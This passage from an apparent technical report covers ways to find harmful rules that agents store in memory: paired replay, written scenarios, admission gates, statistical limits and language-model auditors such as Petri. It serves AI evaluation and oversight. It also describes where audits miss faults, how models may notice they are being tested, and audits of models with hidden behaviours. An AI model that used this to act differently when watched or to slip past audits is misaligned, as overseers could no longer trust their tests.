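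A working copy of the environment avoids this because it can respond to new actions. *MemGym* (2026) uses both approaches, with lightweight text-only replays for broad coverage and full snapshots of the software environment where the result has to be reliable. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) points out that trying the alternatives in a live environment is risky because the first attempt can alter the state that the second one needs.

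Some states can't be restored, for example because a customer has already replied or another company's website has changed. Guo and colleagues discarded every replay whose restored state didn't match the original. This is sensible, but it limits the result to situations that are easy to restore. That could be a serious gap for the invented rule, because intermittent faults often depend on timing, so the copies may be least faithful in the situations where the rule does damage.

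This problem occurred on real hardware in the robot study. Recomputing the robot's decisions from saved inputs gave identical actions every time, but repeating the physical runs did not reproduce the robot's direction of movement. Changing the random seed shifted its joints by 0.067 radians on average, while swapping its memory shifted them by 0.008. With that much noise, a single pair of physical runs provides almost no information about the memory's effect.

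Averaging several replays reduces only errors that are as likely to raise the result as to lower it. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) tested this while training coding agents, by replacing some replayed outputs with outputs from other runs. The agents did gradually worse as the share of replaced outputs grew, and averaging two replays instead of using one recovered 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points. If the restored environment is always slightly easier than the real one, more replays will make the estimate more precise but won't remove that bias.

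Withholding the rule also shortens the prompt and moves the other memories up, which can change behaviour for reasons unrelated to the rule's advice. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates include these effects of length and position. If the retrieval software fills the gap with the next memory on its list, the team is comparing two memories instead of testing one.

Controls can measure the effect of the edit itself. The team can replace the rule with neutral text of the same length, preferably in two or three versions, since no text is certain to be neutral. It can also remove the rule and put the same text back, which should change nothing. The robot study did this with whole histories. Rebuilding a robot's memory from its own history preserved success in 95 of 96 runs, while inserting the opposite history reduced success to zero, so the failures came from the content rather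 than the act of replacement.

Even a clean removal may take away more than the part being tested. When Reveron-Fonseca erased the network's memory at every step, success fell by 28 percentage points. Giving the network only the number of steps taken so far, with its memory still erased, restored 24 of those points, so most of the memory's benefit had come from tracking time rather than remembering the map.

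The invented rule also combines two pieces of advice: rerun a failed test, and accept the change if the test then passes. Removing the whole rule tests both at once. A third copy that keeps the rerun but drops the acceptance would show which part causes the harm, and its shortened rule is a candidate for the repair.

A replay that shows no difference doesn't prove a rule harmless either. Another memory may contain the same advice, so the agent behaves the same way without the rule. The replay also stops at the end of the episode, before the agent writes new lessons from it, so it doesn't measure any harm from later lessons that the rule influenced.

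## Writing scenarios that make a known rule fire

Paired replay uses situations that have already happened, and the invented rule about failing tests supplies only ten a day. Agents usually store learned rules as readable text, so the team can work out from the wording when a rule will fire and how it could go wrong, then write those situations instead of waiting for them.

### From the wording to test cases

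The team first asks what must be true for the rule's advice to be right. The invented rule's advice is right only if the change did not cause the failure and the second run used the same code, data and settings as the first, but the rule states neither condition.

Software can do part of this work. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillGuard, which looks for stored skills that have gone out of date. A model lists the web addresses, package versions and settings that a skill mentions, identifies which ones the skill depends on, and checks only those against live sources. For example, it would check a version number in an installation command but not one in a comment. A monitor that skipped this sorting had a 40% false alarm rate, while SkillGuard raised no alarms in 599 control cases. With the best of five models, SkillGuard caught 76% of known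 changes.

SkillGuard can miss assumptions that the text leaves implicit, and the invented rule's problem is a condition that nobody wrote down. Either a person or a model told to look for unstated conditions has to supply it.

For each condition, the team writes cases where it holds and cases where it is quietly false. It also writes *near misses*, which resemble the rule's trigger but lie outside it, so the rule should change nothing. Four scenarios for the invented rule could be:

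| Scenario | What happens | Right decision | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow outside service | The change corrects a help message. A test that calls an address service times out, then passes. It fails equally often on the old code. | Merge | Whether the rule helps |
| Shared cache | The change lets two processes share a cache. A payment test fails, then passes. It fails once in 20 runs on the new code and never on the old. | Hold back | Harm when the change caused the failure |
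| Leftover file | The change breaks the set-up of a new machine. The first run fails but leaves a file behind, so the second run passes. | Hold back | Harm when the second run didn't repeat the first |
| Repeated timeout | The change slows a database query. A test times out three times and never passes. | Hold back | Whether the agent stretches the rule |

The shared-cache test would usually pass the first time, and then the rule wouldn't fire. So the team forces one failure and one pass, and leaves later runs to chance so that a careful agent can still find the fault. An agent that runs the test 59 more times has a 95% chance of seeing it fail again.

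The team runs each scenario with and without the rule and compares how often the agent makes the right decision. If the rule helps with the slow service but hurts with the shared cache, it probably needs another condition. If the rule changes how the agent handles the repeated timeout, the agent is applying it more widely than its wording allows.

Tang and colleagues automate this with a method called Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution (FGSE). A model writes each lesson as a record with a condition, a change in behaviour, an expected effect and a way to check it. The software then picks cases at the edge of the condition, cases that break it, cases that look similar but need a different action, and tasks the agent already solves. With about eight cases per lesson, this selection found roughly twice as many bad lessons as random selection did.

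In one example, an agent learned to edit the existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". The rule did harm when the user wanted to create a second event, cancel an event or change only a reminder, and it failed 3 of the 16 tests meant to expose such mistakes. The software narrowed the condition to requests that explicitly change the time of exactly one matching event. The new version failed none of its 16 tests and kept 73% of the original benefit.

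### When scenarios beat logs

Scenarios save the most when a rule fires rarely, as the invented one does: 290 scenarios per group replace 29,000 episodes of traffic.

Testing only the cases where the rule does harm reduces the number of scenarios needed even further. Suppose the change itself caused the test failure in a fifth of real firings. In those, the agent succeeds 80% of the time without the rule and 30% with it, and in the other firings the rule makes no difference. The average effect is still 20% × 50 = 10 points. If the team writes only cases like the shared cache, the effect is 50 points, and about 20 scenarios per group are enough to detect it.

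The advantage of writing scenarios shrinks when a rule fires often. A rule that fired in 10% of episodes would fire 100 times a day, so a live comparison would reach 580 firings in six days. Writing hundreds of realistic scenarios could take longer than that. Logs can also contain kinds of failure that nobody thought to write a scenario for.

### From a test result to real harm

A 50-point drop in the dangerous scenarios sounds alarming, but it doesn't tell the team how many failures the rule causes. For that it needs two numbers from real logs:

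harm = trigger rate × share of firings that are dangerous × effect in dangerous cases

1% × 20% × 50 points = 0.1 points

That is one extra failure a day. The same rule would cause ten a day if it fired in 10% of episodes, and one every hundred days if it fired in 0.01%. The scenario results would be identical in all three cases.

The mix of scenarios also affects the estimate. If half of the team's scenarios are dangerous, the average drop is 25 points. Multiplying that by the trigger rate gives an estimated harm of 0.25 points, two and a half times the true harm.

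To estimate the dangerous share, the team could take 50 real firings, about five days' worth, and run each disputed test many times on the code before and after the change. If the change caused the failure in 10 of the 50, the 95% interval for the share is about 11% to 33%, which puts the harm between 0.06 and 0.17 points. More scenarios wouldn't narrow that range, because the uncertainty comes from the logs. (A new rule has no firings to count, but old logs still show how often a test failed once and then passed.)

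### How scenarios mislead

Invented cases may not resemble real use. A fault in a 200-line project is easier to find than the same fault in a large codebase, so the agent may catch it whatever the rule advises. Tang and colleagues give an upper limit for this error. If tests show that a rule fails in at most 5% of near misses and similar cases, but a tenth of the real cases differ from the test cases, the real failure rate could be as high as 15%. The team can keep the difference small by starting from a logged episode and changing one fact. It can also check that the agent without the rule succeeds about as often in the scenarios as in similar real episodes.

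The agent may also behave differently when a scenario looks like a test. A tidy project with no history and one suspicious failure could prompt it to investigate when it would normally have merged. Random assignment doesn't fix this, because both versions see the same hints. If the hints make the agent ignore the rule in half the scenarios, the measured effect is half the real one. If the rule changes the agent's decision much more often in paired replays of real firings than in the scenarios, the scenarios are probably too artificial.

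Finally, a rule's text can be a poor guide to what the agent does with it. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, had an agent write lessons from important decisions in ALFWorld, a simulated household. They restored each decision point and measured how the lesson changed the probability of each type of action. Most of the 2,785 lessons had little effect. Some made the good action they were drawn from less likely, or the mistake they were drawn from more likely.

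When the agent kept only lessons that had a clear effect in the right direction, it stored 41% fewer of them, and its success rate on new tasks rose from 73% to 96%. Selecting lessons by the size of the effect alone raised it to only 75%. This is a reason to check that a rule changes decisions in the intended way before measuring its harm. The check wouldn't catch the invented rule, though, because Yin and colleagues test each lesson in the situation it came from, where the rule was right.

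### Testing a rule before the agent stores it

The best time to run the scenarios is before the rule enters memory. The rule hasn't yet influenced any episodes or later lessons, so the agent without the rule is a clean baseline. Once the rule is stored, the episodes and lessons it influences can cause the same mistake in the comparison group.

Published *admission tests* differ mainly in what counts as harm. FGSE temporarily adds a lesson and runs 40 cases with and without it. It stores the lesson if success on 8 intended tasks rises by at least 3 points, no more than 5% of 16 near misses and similar cases go wrong, and the average loss on 16 tasks the agent already solves is at most 1 point.

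*ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for personal assistants that checks for inappropriate use of a memory. In one example, a user asks for a restaurant for a vegetarian colleague, and the assistant notes that the user is vegetarian. ConMem writes one request where the memory should help, one where it should make no difference, and one where a person, date or setting has changed. A judge compares the answers with and without the memory, and a second check tests whether the memory caused the difference. Helpful uses add to a score and risky ones subtract from it. ConMem stores the memory if the total is positive, and another judge decides ties.

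*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to change an agent's prompts, code and tools without damaging its performance on tasks that already went well. A change must help enough on tasks the agent used to fail, without altering results too much on the others. Both requirements are tested with confidence limits instead of raw averages, so a promising change fails if there is too little evidence for it.

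*Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces OASE, a method for agents that compete in simulated auctions and markets against opponents that also learn. OASE, by contrast, adopts a revised skill library based only on its average payoff, which must exceed the current library's by at least 0.005 across 64 paired games with the same random events and the same past opponents. Four agents together adopted about 0.75 revisions per round, compared with 4 for a method that adopted nearly every revision. OASE's agents finished closer to the theoretically correct strategy in both games, but no experiment removed only this payoff test, so other parts of the method could explain the improvement.

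Near misses can reveal harm that an average hides. Without near misses and similar cases, the harmful share of the lessons FGSE stored rose from 3.6% to 10.6%.

Sixteen cases are still too few to enforce a 5% limit. One failure in 16 is already 6.25%, so a lesson has to pass them all. A lesson that fails 10% of such cases will pass all 16 19% of the time. The team would need 59 cases without a failure to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 5%. Tang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a version of the gate that uses confidence limits, but their experiments used the raw rates.

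The same gate can reject good lessons by chance, because it counts any drop in score as a failure. The next table assumes one run per version and a lesson that does no harm in any of the 16 cases.

| Disagreement between identical copies of the agent | Chance of rejecting the harmless lesson |
|---|---|
| 2% | 15% |
| 20% | 81% |
| 32% | 94% |

A rule like this therefore suits only agents whose results are very repeatable. Tang and colleagues use matched random seeds to reduce the noise, but paired replay showed that this can help very little once two runs diverge.

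The number of runs is also a problem. If the invented agent writes ten lessons a day, testing each with 580 runs takes 5,800 runs a day, almost six times the agent's real workload. Testing all ten lessons on 20 dangerous scenarios per version takes only 400 runs a day, and the team can save the 580-run test for lessons that fire often or could do serious damage.

### Showing that harm is below a limit

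If the team tests the invented rule on 30 scenarios per version, with a realistic mix of cases, and finds no significant difference, that is only weak evidence that the rule is harmless. If the rule actually lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points, a test this small misses the harm about 85% of the time. If both versions succeeded in 24 of 30 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from 20 points of harm to 20 points of benefit.

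To clear a rule, the team has to reverse the burden of proof. It chooses the largest harm it will accept, and stores the rule only if the data rule out anything worse. Statisticians call this a *non-inferiority test*. With 95% confidence and an 80% chance of clearing a rule that truly has no effect:

scenarios per group = 6.18 × (0.16 + 0.16) / limit²

For a limit of 5 points:

6.18 × 0.32 / 0.05² ≈ 790

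| Largest harm accepted when the rule fires | Same limit over all episodes, if q is 1% | Scenarios per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.1 points | 200 |
| 5 points | 0.05 points | 790 |
| 2 points | 0.02 points | 4,900 |
| 1 point | 0.01 points | 20,000 |

A rule as harmful as the invented one would almost never pass the test with a 5-point limit. But the test would also reject one in five harmless rules, and reducing that to one in ten takes about 1,100 scenarios per group. A rule that does 2 points of harm is within the limit but close to it, so it takes about 2,300 scenarios per group for such a rule to pass 80% of the time. These numbers assume independent scenarios, so variants of one template count for less than the same number of unrelated scenarios.

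The more often a rule fires, the stricter the limit on harm per firing has to be. Suppose the team will accept one extra failure every two days, or 0.05 points overall. If the rule fires in 1% of episodes, the limit is 5 points of harm per firing. If it fires in 10%, the limit is only half a point, and the test needs about 79,000 scenarios per group.

The team can reduce the number of scenarios by testing only the dangerous cases. If at most a third of firings are dangerous and the rule does no harm in the rest, a limit of 15 points of harm in the dangerous cases keeps the average below 5. Testing for that limit takes about 90 scenarios per group instead of 790, but the result depends on the assumption about the other firings.

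Pairing also reduces the number of runs needed here. If two identical copies of the agent disagree in 20% of scenarios, the 5-point limit requires about 500 scenarios, each run with and without the rule, for a total of 1,000 runs instead of 1,580.

### Useful rules that strict gates reject

An agent that can't store useful rules stops improving, so a gate can do harm by being too strict. Zhang and colleagues, who built OASE, warn that an overly cautious gate could freeze their agents' strategies. The published results cover harmful rules that get through in much more detail than useful rules that get blocked.

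| Method | Harm that got through | Useful items rejected or wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FGSE | 3.6% of stored lessons were harmful | Not reported (it stored 104 of 380 candidates in one run) |
| ConMem | Stored 182 of 300 bad memories | 86 of 779 good memories |
| SkillGuard | Missed 10 of 22 outdated real skills | 2 of 27 current ones, which reviewers later judged outdated |
| OASE | Not reported | Not reported |
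| Cai and colleagues | Both adopted changes met the target in a later audit | 93 of 95 that appeared to meet the target in that audit |

Judged against users' labels for each memory, ConMem made the right choice for 75.2% of memories, while storing everything would have been right for 72.2%. It was weakest on memories that the assistant applied in the wrong context, catching only 4 of 31. These memories are the closest match to a rule with a missing condition. A rival method based on MemoryBank caught 70% of all the bad memories but also rejected 34% of the good ones.

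Whether ConMem's error rates are acceptable depends on how common bad memories are. In its own test, where 28% of memories were bad, it blocked 118 bad memories and 86 good ones. If only 10% were bad, it would block about ten good memories for every four bad ones. ConMem would then be worth using only if letting in a bad memory did at least two and a half times as much harm as blocking a good one.

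Cai and colleagues' experiment is the clearest sign that strict gates can stop progress. They generated 288 changes to an agent that solves data-science programming problems and validated each on 48 tasks. Only two passed. In a later audit with repeated runs on other tasks, 95 appeared to meet the same target for gains and stability. Some of those probably met it by chance, since the audit used only 56 tasks per setting. The target also allowed large changes on tasks that the agent already solved, so meeting it didn't guarantee an overall improvement.

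At least one rejection was clearly a mistake. The rejected change had an estimated benefit of 14.6 points on previously failed tasks, measured as a share of all tasks. But 48 tasks provided too little evidence, so the lower confidence limit was 3.8, and the gate required 5. Fresh runs confirmed that the change raised overall success on the audit tasks by at least 5.6 points.

The direct remedy is to collect more evidence, but in the worst case this takes more runs as the agent improves. In Cai and colleagues' analysis, the minimum number of runs doubles each time the agent's remaining room for improvement halves.

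A better measure of harm can keep the gate from rejecting some useful lessons, without extra runs. Cai and colleagues' basic acceptance rule treats every change on previously successful tasks as a possible loss. Suppose a lesson adds 5 points to the average by fixing tasks that the agent used to fail, and shifts results on the other 80% of tasks by 7 points on average. The guaranteed gain is 5 − 0.8 × 7 = −0.6 points, so the gate rejects the lesson. If only 2 of those 7 points are losses and the rest are improvements, a rule that counts only losses gives 5 − 0.8 × 2 = 3.4 points, before allowing for measurement error.

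Narrowing a rule is often better than rejecting it, as with the calendar lesson. When Tang and colleagues switched narrowing off, their agent's average score on AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps, fell from 78.8% to 75.4%. For the invented rule, the obvious repair is to require the agent to run the disputed test repeatedly on the old and new code before calling it unreliable. The team can check the repair on the same four scenarios. The repaired rule should still let the agent merge the change with the slow outside service but stop it from merging the one with the shared cache.

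A team can also admit rules more freely if it keeps checking them afterwards. FGSE stops using a stored lesson when its expected effect too often fails to appear. Without this monitoring, the share of harmful lessons rose from 3.6% to 6.5%. But such monitoring depends on visible failures, and the invented rule's failures can stay hidden for weeks.

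## Searching for failures when the trigger is unknown

A team can write scenarios to test a rule only if it suspects that rule. The invented agent may have 500 rules in memory, and a reviewer who agrees that a test is unreliable if it fails and then passes would see nothing wrong with the harmful rule. *Adversarial search* looks for situations where the agent fails, without starting from a particular rule.

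In simulators where the failure is obvious, such as a crash or a fall, search has found the first failure in hundreds or thousands of times fewer episodes than waiting for one to occur. A mildly harmful rule is harder to find because the agent often fails without it too. For the invented rule, an undirected search needs more runs than reading the logs does. Search needs fewer only if it can make the dangerous situations several times more common than they are in real work.

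### The mileage calculation

Developers of self-driving cars faced this problem early because fatal crashes are rare. The death rate for American drivers was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. The calculation is the same one that gave 299 episodes for a 1% trigger rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

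If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, showing this with 80% power would take 11 billion miles of driving, or about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers also need other methods, such as simulation and accelerated testing. According to a 2025 mailing-list post titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, later researchers have studied how much accident-free driving adds to the confidence that engineers already had. Strong claims remain hard to prove with that approach too.

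### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

An early search method comes from Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. Their agents were neural networks that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated humanoid standing. The search works like this:

1. During training, record each episode's starting condition, how far training had got, and whether the agent failed.
2. Train a second network on these records to predict the chance of failure.
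3. Draw a batch of ordinary starting conditions and pick the one with the highest predicted chance of failure for the finished agent.
4. Run the agent from there. If it doesn't fail, draw a new batch and try again.

The finished humanoid fell only about once in 110,000 episodes, too rarely to train the predictor on. Its earlier versions fell much more often and in related ways, so the predictor could learn from their falls which starting positions were difficult.

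| Task | Episodes to first failure, random testing | Episodes to first failure, search | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

These are medians over five agents per task. The saving in time is smaller because the predictor needs training. For the humanoid, random testing took 77 hours, while the search took 70 minutes of training and 6 minutes of testing, which is about 61 times faster overall.

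Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. This often found failures, but one humanoid had learned to handle all of those conditions and could still fall when started in others.

The predictor is useful only if the finished agent fails in the same kinds of situation as the weaker versions. A learned rule could easily break that assumption, because older snapshots of the agent don't contain the rule, so their failures don't reveal it. A smaller model that reads the same memory might be a better stand-in, since it may follow the rule with less judgement. But it would also make many mistakes unrelated to the memory, so the team would have to train the predictor on the difference between runs with and without the memory.

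### Training the surroundings to cause trouble

That search chooses only where an episode starts, while *adaptive stress testing* also controls what happens next. A second program runs the agent's surroundings, such as the other cars on the road, and learns by trial and error to make the agent fail. In the usual version, the program earns a reward for each failure and a larger reward when the events leading to the failure were likely, which steers it away from freak accidents. For the maintenance agent, the program could decide which tests time out and in what order two processes finish.

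A program can't learn from failures it hardly ever causes. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a network to control the eight cars nearest to a simulated self-driving car. The network earned 20 points for a crash and nothing otherwise. It made no progress with ordinary training, because almost every moment of driving was unrelated to a crash.

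Feng and colleagues then discarded the 99.3% of time steps in which no crash was close. From the remaining data, the network learned to cause crashes. In one crash, three cars together boxed in the self-driving car.

They could tell which moments mattered because software can estimate the risk of a crash in the next second from the cars' positions and speeds. Nobody has an equivalent measure of how close a coding agent is to a slightly wrong decision.

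### Making rare situations common, then reweighting

Like constructed scenarios, a search changes the mix of situations, so the failure rate it finds is not the rate in real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that scores 94% on a test set of mostly cats, 86% on one of mostly dogs, and 90.7% at the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany.

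*Importance sampling* corrects for the mix by weighting each result:

weight = how often the situation occurs in real use / how often it occurs in the test

estimated failure rate = sum of the weights of all failures / number of runs

Suppose the invented team can pick out tasks that might involve an unreliable test. They make up 2% of real tasks. The rule causes a failure in 5% of them and in none of the others, and the team can recognise these failures. It draws half of its test tasks from this group, so the weights are:

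suspicious tasks: 2% / 50% = 0.04

other tasks: 98% / 50% = 1.96

In 1,000 runs, about 500 tasks are suspicious, and 25 of those end in a failure that the rule caused. The raw rate is 2.5%, but the weighted rate is:

25 × 0.04 / 1,000 = 0.1%

This is the true rate. Its standard error is about 0.02 percentage points, and the team would need about 26,000 ordinary episodes to match that precision. A sample of 1,000 would contain no such failure 37% of the time.

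The weights can also make the estimate unreliable. If the rule caused a single failure among the other tasks, that failure would count as much as 49 failures among the suspicious ones and raise the estimate from 0.1% to about 0.3%. If such failures exist but are rare, most samples will miss them and the estimate will usually be too low. Weighting also cannot account for failures in kinds of situations the team never tests.

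Uesato and colleagues also used their predictor to estimate the failure rate. They raised the frequency of each starting condition in proportion to the square root of its predicted chance of failure, so if one condition was 100 times as likely as another to cause a failure, its frequency was raised 10 times as much. To get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, they needed 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000, and 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000. These reductions, 14-fold and 34-fold, are much smaller than those for finding a first failure, because an estimate has to cover every important kind of failure.

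Five years later, Feng and colleagues reduced the testing needed by much more. In their main system, the surrounding cars drove normally except at selected moments, when one of them made a dangerous move with a learned probability. On a simulated two-lane highway, this raised the crash rate from about one in 6 million drives to one in 300. After reweighting, the results matched the crash rates in normal traffic, both overall and for each type of crash.

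| Test | Drives needed in normal traffic | Drives needed with trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated highway | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 |

In each case the goal was to estimate the true crash rate to within about 30%. The real car drove on an empty track while its software received simulated traffic.

This doesn't mean a short test could replace Kalra and Paddock's 11 billion miles of driving. Feng and colleagues counted crashes with simulated cars, not deaths on real roads, and they varied the traffic and the road layout but not conditions such as the weather. They also had large records of normal driving, which let them calculate how likely each manoeuvre was.

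Agent developers rarely have such probabilities for tasks written in ordinary language. If a language model invents a scenario, nothing in the scenario shows how often it will occur. A team that wants to reweight its results should therefore draw tasks from its own logs, where it can count how common each type is.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A test can provide useful information even when nothing goes wrong. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each prompt would produce a bad answer, instead of recording only whether it did. The highest of these probabilities, p, usually rises as more prompts are added. They found that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by roughly the same factor.

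As an illustration, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 1% chance of producing a bad answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 5% chance. Then −ln p falls from 4.61 to 3.00, a factor of 0.65. Applying the same factor again gives:

10,000 prompts: −ln p = 1.95, so p ≈ 14%

100,000 prompts: −ln p = 1.27, so p ≈ 28%

Jones and colleagues tested this on older Claude models, using requests for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a wide margin, but simply counting the bad answers to the 900 prompts might have found none.

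They also used the forecasts to decide whether to spend a search budget on many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. Following the forecasts gave the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better in more settings. When one option uncovered more than 100 times as much risk as the other, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

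The hypothetical team could rerun 1,000 logged tasks many times each and examine those with the highest failure rates. Most of those would be hard tasks, because the agent fails a fifth of its tasks anyway. The forecast becomes useful if the team counts one specific mistake, such as merging a change that caused a failed test, but a team that knows which mistake to count already has a good idea of what is wrong.

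### Language-model auditors

Newer tools let a language model run the search. Anthropic released one of them, Petri, in 2025. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes its three roles: an auditor, a target and a judge. An audit works roughly like this:

1. A person gives the auditor a short instruction about what to look for.
2. The auditor invents a situation. It writes the target's instructions, plays the user and makes up the responses of any tools.
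3. The target responds, seeing only what the auditor has written.
4. The auditor adapts its next message, or goes back to an earlier point and tries something else.
5. The judge reads the whole conversation and scores it from 1 to 10 on measures such as how concerning the target's behaviour was.

Bloom, another tool from 2025, takes a description of one behaviour and generates many scenarios to measure how often it occurs. Petri 2.0, released in 2026, added more scenarios and better ways to keep models from noticing they are being tested.

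These tools look mainly for dramatic misbehaviour. *AuditBench* (2026) used Petri on models with hidden behaviours. The auditor ran each of 106 standard instructions three times, producing about 318 conversations per model. An investigating agent then received the 50 that the judge scored most concerning or bizarre.

If the invented rule fired as often in such conversations as it does in real work, 318 of them would contain, on average, about three firings and a third of an extra failure. Even if a failure occurred, the judge would probably not rank it in the top 50, because merging a reasonable-looking change is neither concerning nor bizarre.

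Average scores may not reveal mild differences either. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) ran 1,500 Petri audits on GPT-4.1 and on each of four versions of it with different additional training. GPT-4.1 averaged 2.82, and the other versions averaged between 2.91 and 3.04. The audits covered 15 types of failure with 100 instructions each, and scores within a type were correlated. Even if that correlation were only 0.1, 1,500 audits would estimate the average about as precisely as 138 independent ones (a design effect of 10.9).

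Giving the auditor access to the agent's code and logs may not improve its search. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) tested Petri with a codebase and with records of the target's earlier behaviour. In some cases the codebase led the auditor to elicit less of the behaviour it was looking for, and the records gave no convincing benefit, although presenting them more carefully might help.

### Why the success rate is a poor measure of a search

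A search that makes every agent fail can't show which agent has a fault. Kaur compares two rates: how often a search succeeds on a faulty system and how often it succeeds on a sound one. In an illustrative case with rates of 90% and 10%, suppose one run of the search finds nothing. The odds that the system is faulty are then multiplied by:

(1 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.10) = 1/9

If a faulty model misbehaves on one prompt in 1,000 and a sound model does so half as often, an ordinary test set would need about 4,400 prompts without a bad answer to provide as much evidence. The next table also shows the effect of a run that finds a failure. The rates are illustrative too.

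| Success on faulty systems | Success on sound systems | Change in odds if a run finds nothing | Change in odds if a run finds a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | divided by 9 | multiplied by 9 |
| 90% | 85% | divided by 1.5 | multiplied by 1.06 |
| 90% | 90% | none | none |

A run in this table is one complete search. If an auditor sends a hundred messages and adapts each one to the previous reply, that counts as one run.

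*ANCHOR* (2026) shows how a powerful auditor can run into this problem. It tests coding agents that take real actions, whereas Petri's auditor simulates the tools. None of the agents refused its requests, and all got similarly high harm scores. This is a serious finding about the agents as a group, but the scores barely distinguish one agent from another.

The same thing would happen to the invented team if it counted the search as successful whenever it found any failure. The agent fails one task in five, so a search through 100 tasks will almost certainly find failures whether or not the rule is in memory. The team could estimate the two rates properly by planting a similar rule in one copy of the agent and running the same search on that copy and on a clean one.

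### Picking the hardest tests

Sometimes a team has a large set of tests but can run only some of them. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 ways of choosing tests for AI agents, none of which used the agents' past results. It used published results from ten benchmarks, with 12 to 101 agents each, to check what each choice would have found.

The best way to find failures was usually to have a language model rate the difficulty of each task and then run the tasks it rated hardest. The best way to estimate the success rate was often to group tasks by a feature such as project or length and take tasks from each group in turn. The table gives median results for running 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems.

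| How the 100 tasks were chosen | Failures found | Error in estimated success rate | Cost of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 27.4 | 3.3 points | $45 |
| Hardest, as rated by a model | 53.0 | 25.8 points | $80 |
| Spread across categories | 29.0 | 1.8 points | $47 |

Choosing hard tasks nearly doubled the number of failures found, but hard tasks also cost more to run. This method found 0.66 failures per dollar, compared with 0.61 for random choice, so most of its advantage disappears when the limit is money rather than the number of tasks. Choosing hard tasks could still save time for the people who read the results.

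Failures were also common in these benchmarks, with typical rates from 27% to 77%. More importantly for a learned rule, the agent is likely to fail the hardest tasks anyway. The invented rule does harm on tasks where the agent would otherwise usually succeed, so searching for difficult tasks could lead testers away from those it affects.

### When the harm is mild

A better target is the difference that memory makes. The invented team could run each task once with the agent's memory and once without it, and keep only the tasks that the agent passes without memory and fails with it. It would then repeat the comparison on the tasks it kept. For simplicity, suppose the other rules in memory make no difference and all runs are independent.

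The invented rule does its damage in 0.2% of tasks, where the change itself caused the test failure. In those, the agent succeeds 80% of the time without the rule and 30% with it. The chance that a task survives one round is:

dangerous task: 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%

harmless task: 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%

The table compares a search that draws tasks as they occur in real work with one that makes dangerous tasks ten times as common.

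| | Dangerous tasks left (real mix) | Harmless tasks left (real mix) | Dangerous tasks left (ten times as common) | Harmless tasks left (ten times as common) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 9,980 | 20 | 980 |
| After round 1 | 11 | 1,597 | 11 | 157 |
| After round 2 | 6.3 | 255 | 6.3 | 25 |
| After round 3 | 3.5 | 41 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Total runs | about 24,000 | | about 2,400 | |

With the real mix of tasks, the search uses as many runs as the agent handles in 24 days of normal work. Waiting for a failure to appear in normal work takes far fewer runs, since a reviewer who recognises half of the rule's failures has a 95% chance of finding one within about six days. But that reviewer may have to read about 1,200 failed episodes, while the search leaves 44 tasks to examine. When dangerous tasks are ten times as common, the search takes only 2,400 runs and leaves seven or eight tasks, about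 half of them dangerous.

Three rounds multiply the odds that a task is dangerous by 43. If the rule instead lowered success from 80% to 70% every time it fired, a task where it fired would survive a round 24% of the time, and three rounds would multiply the odds by only 3.4. Falls by a humanoid are much easier to search for because a good humanoid almost never falls and a single fall identifies a weak spot.

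A team that doesn't know the trigger can still raise the share of dangerous tasks in its sample by sampling evenly across types of task, as in Asgari and colleagues' category method. If the logs contain 50 types and the dangerous tasks form one of them, equal sampling raises their share from 0.2% to 2%. The team knows how common each type is, so it can reweight the results. This helps little if the dangerous tasks are scattered across many types, which could well happen with intermittent faults.

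Any search depends on a guess about where to look, which may come from a list of categories, a predictor's training data or an auditor's instructions. The search can miss a fault that the guess doesn't cover. Jones and colleagues note that methods that optimise prompts to produce a behaviour can search the wrong kind of input or settle on a poor solution. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the search. If each gets half of the budget, the combination takes at most about twice as long to find a failure as random testing alone.

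Jones and colleagues point out that search can also find failures that hardly ever happen in practice. An auditor might discover that the maintenance agent merges a bad change when a test runs during the switch to daylight saving time and the log is written in two languages. That would be a real fault, but fixing it might prevent only one failure in a decade. Before changing the memory, the team should count similar tasks in its logs. If it finds none in 30,000 episodes, such tasks probably make up less than 0.01% of the agent's work.

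## Finding and removing every copy of the rule

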